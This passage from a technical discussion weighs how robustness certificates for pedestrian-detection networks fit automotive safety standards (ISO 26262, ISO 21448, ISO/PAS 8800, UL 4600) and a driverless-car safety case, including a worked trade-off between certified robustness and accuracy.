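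Their formula shows how demanding a promise over time can be. To keep the failure probability over H steps below ε, each step may fail with a probability of at most

1 − (1 − ε)^(1/H).

A 1% limit over 50 steps is about 0.02% per step. At that per-step limit and the 85% confidence level, the method would need about 72 million calibration samples. It also assumes that the lead car's accelerations are independent from one step to the next, but a braking driver usually keeps braking for a while. The method accounts only for uncertainty in the lead car's acceleration, so it doesn't cover a lead car that the perception system has missed.

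None of these methods takes pixel labels as its input. A simple way to use certified labels would be to treat only certified road as drivable and to limit the speed so that the car can always stop within it. The stopping-distance formula of Vassilev and colleagues gives about 27 metres for a car at 50 km/h on dry asphalt with a reaction time of one second, so the car could keep that speed if the certified road extended 30 metres ahead. This rule would protect against attacks within R that make the network label an obstacle as road, but not against errors in which the network consistently labels a person as road.

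### What safety standards ask of perception

Existing safety standards address perception mainly through tests, error rates and risk analysis. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) examined several of these standards and found no common method for testing perception in the real world.

ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It relies on engineers being able to specify what every function should do and then verify it. This works for a brake controller, but nobody can specify everything that counts as a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. A certificate is unusual in giving engineers an exact requirement they can prove, that the label stays the same within R, but it does not specify what counts as a pedestrian.

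ISO 21448 deals with vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing has broken. Engineers have to look for conditions that could trigger such behaviour, such as a low sun or unusual reflections, and assess the risk. The earlier version, ISO/PAS 21448, which Hoss and colleagues discuss, was written for driver assistance and, by its own account, probably did not go far enough for higher levels of automation. Abrecht and colleagues explain how the approach applies to neural networks. In their example, an adversarial patch is the trigger, the network's brittleness is the underlying weakness, a missed stop sign is the faulty output, and a car that fails to stop is the hazard. A certificate could be evidence that the network does not have this weakness, but only for the changes it covers. ISO 21448 also requires companies to show that the remaining risk from unknown situations is acceptable,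 and to keep monitoring their vehicles in use.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Abrecht and colleagues say that the idea of "safety concerns" helped inspire it. Their own list of fourteen such concerns includes brittleness, for which they name adversarial training and sensor fusion as possible remedies. Neither comes with a robustness proof, so an approach of this kind allows certificates but does not require them.

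Under UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, a company presents a safety case, a structured set of claims with arguments and evidence for each. According to Hoss and colleagues, the evidence that perception works acceptably must include at least the rates of missed objects and false detections. The company may add other relevant measures, and certified accuracy could be one, but it could not replace the two required rates.

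Vehicle regulation is more concrete in some places. The UN rule for automated lane keeping covers cars that drive themselves on motorways but may ask the driver to take over. It sets a minimum field of view and requires the car to detect conditions that reduce it. Tests should include small targets, such as pedestrians and motorcycles, near the edges of that field. In the United States, the federal guidance that Hoss and colleagues reviewed left companies to choose and document their own safety process. In the recalls and investigations of 2025 and 2026, the regulator acted on what vehicles did on the road, not on mathematical properties of their networks.

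None of the requirements that Hoss and colleagues describe includes a robustness certificate. A company could therefore meet them all without one, and having one would not exempt it from any of them.

### A safety argument with one certified claim

Suppose a company wants to argue that its car will avoid pedestrians on city streets at up to 50 km/h. A certificate could support one claim in that argument, and the others would need different evidence.

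| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| No change within R can turn a certified "person" label into another class | The proof, an independent check of the code, and certificates computed while the car drives |
| Attackers cannot make other harmful changes | Security analysis of the camera and its data connection, and separate tests or certificates for posters and other objects |
| The labels are correct in the conditions where the car will drive | Annotated images of those conditions, including people who are lying down or pushing bicycles, with certified errors reported separately |
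| The software finds pedestrians before the car reaches its stopping distance | The share of pedestrians missed, by distance, light and weather |
| It keeps track of them | Annotated video that includes abstentions and changes of class |
| The planner responds properly | Simulator and test-track trials with correct, missing and wrong labels |
| The car can carry out the response | Measured delays, and braking tests on dry and wet roads |
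| The response does not create a greater danger | Rates of needless stops, and tests with traffic behind the car |
| The estimates remain valid after release | Monitoring in use, and checks that software fixes have worked |

The second claim is harder to defend than it looks, because an attacker who can alter the stored image has no obvious reason to keep the change below R. Nobody in a driverless car is comparing the image with the street. The company therefore has to explain what would limit the change. It could protect the camera's data with cryptographic authentication, but that detects tampering of any size, so if it works, the certificate is only a second line of defence against this kind of attack. Posters and stickers bypass the authentication, but they also change the image too much to stay within a small l2 ball.

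The claims also affect one another, since a certified network is usually less accurate than an ordinary one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in ten million encounters with pedestrians, ordinary labelling errors cause 10 collisions, lost tracks and planning errors cause 10 more, and attacks within R cause 0.1 on average. A perfect certificate would prevent the 0.1, but if the certified network's lower accuracy raised the number of collisions from labelling errors by just 1%, it would cancel that benefit. If attacks were frequent, the certified network could easily be the safer one. To justify using it, the company would need to estimate both the collisions from attacks that it would prevent and the collisions from ordinary errors that it would add.
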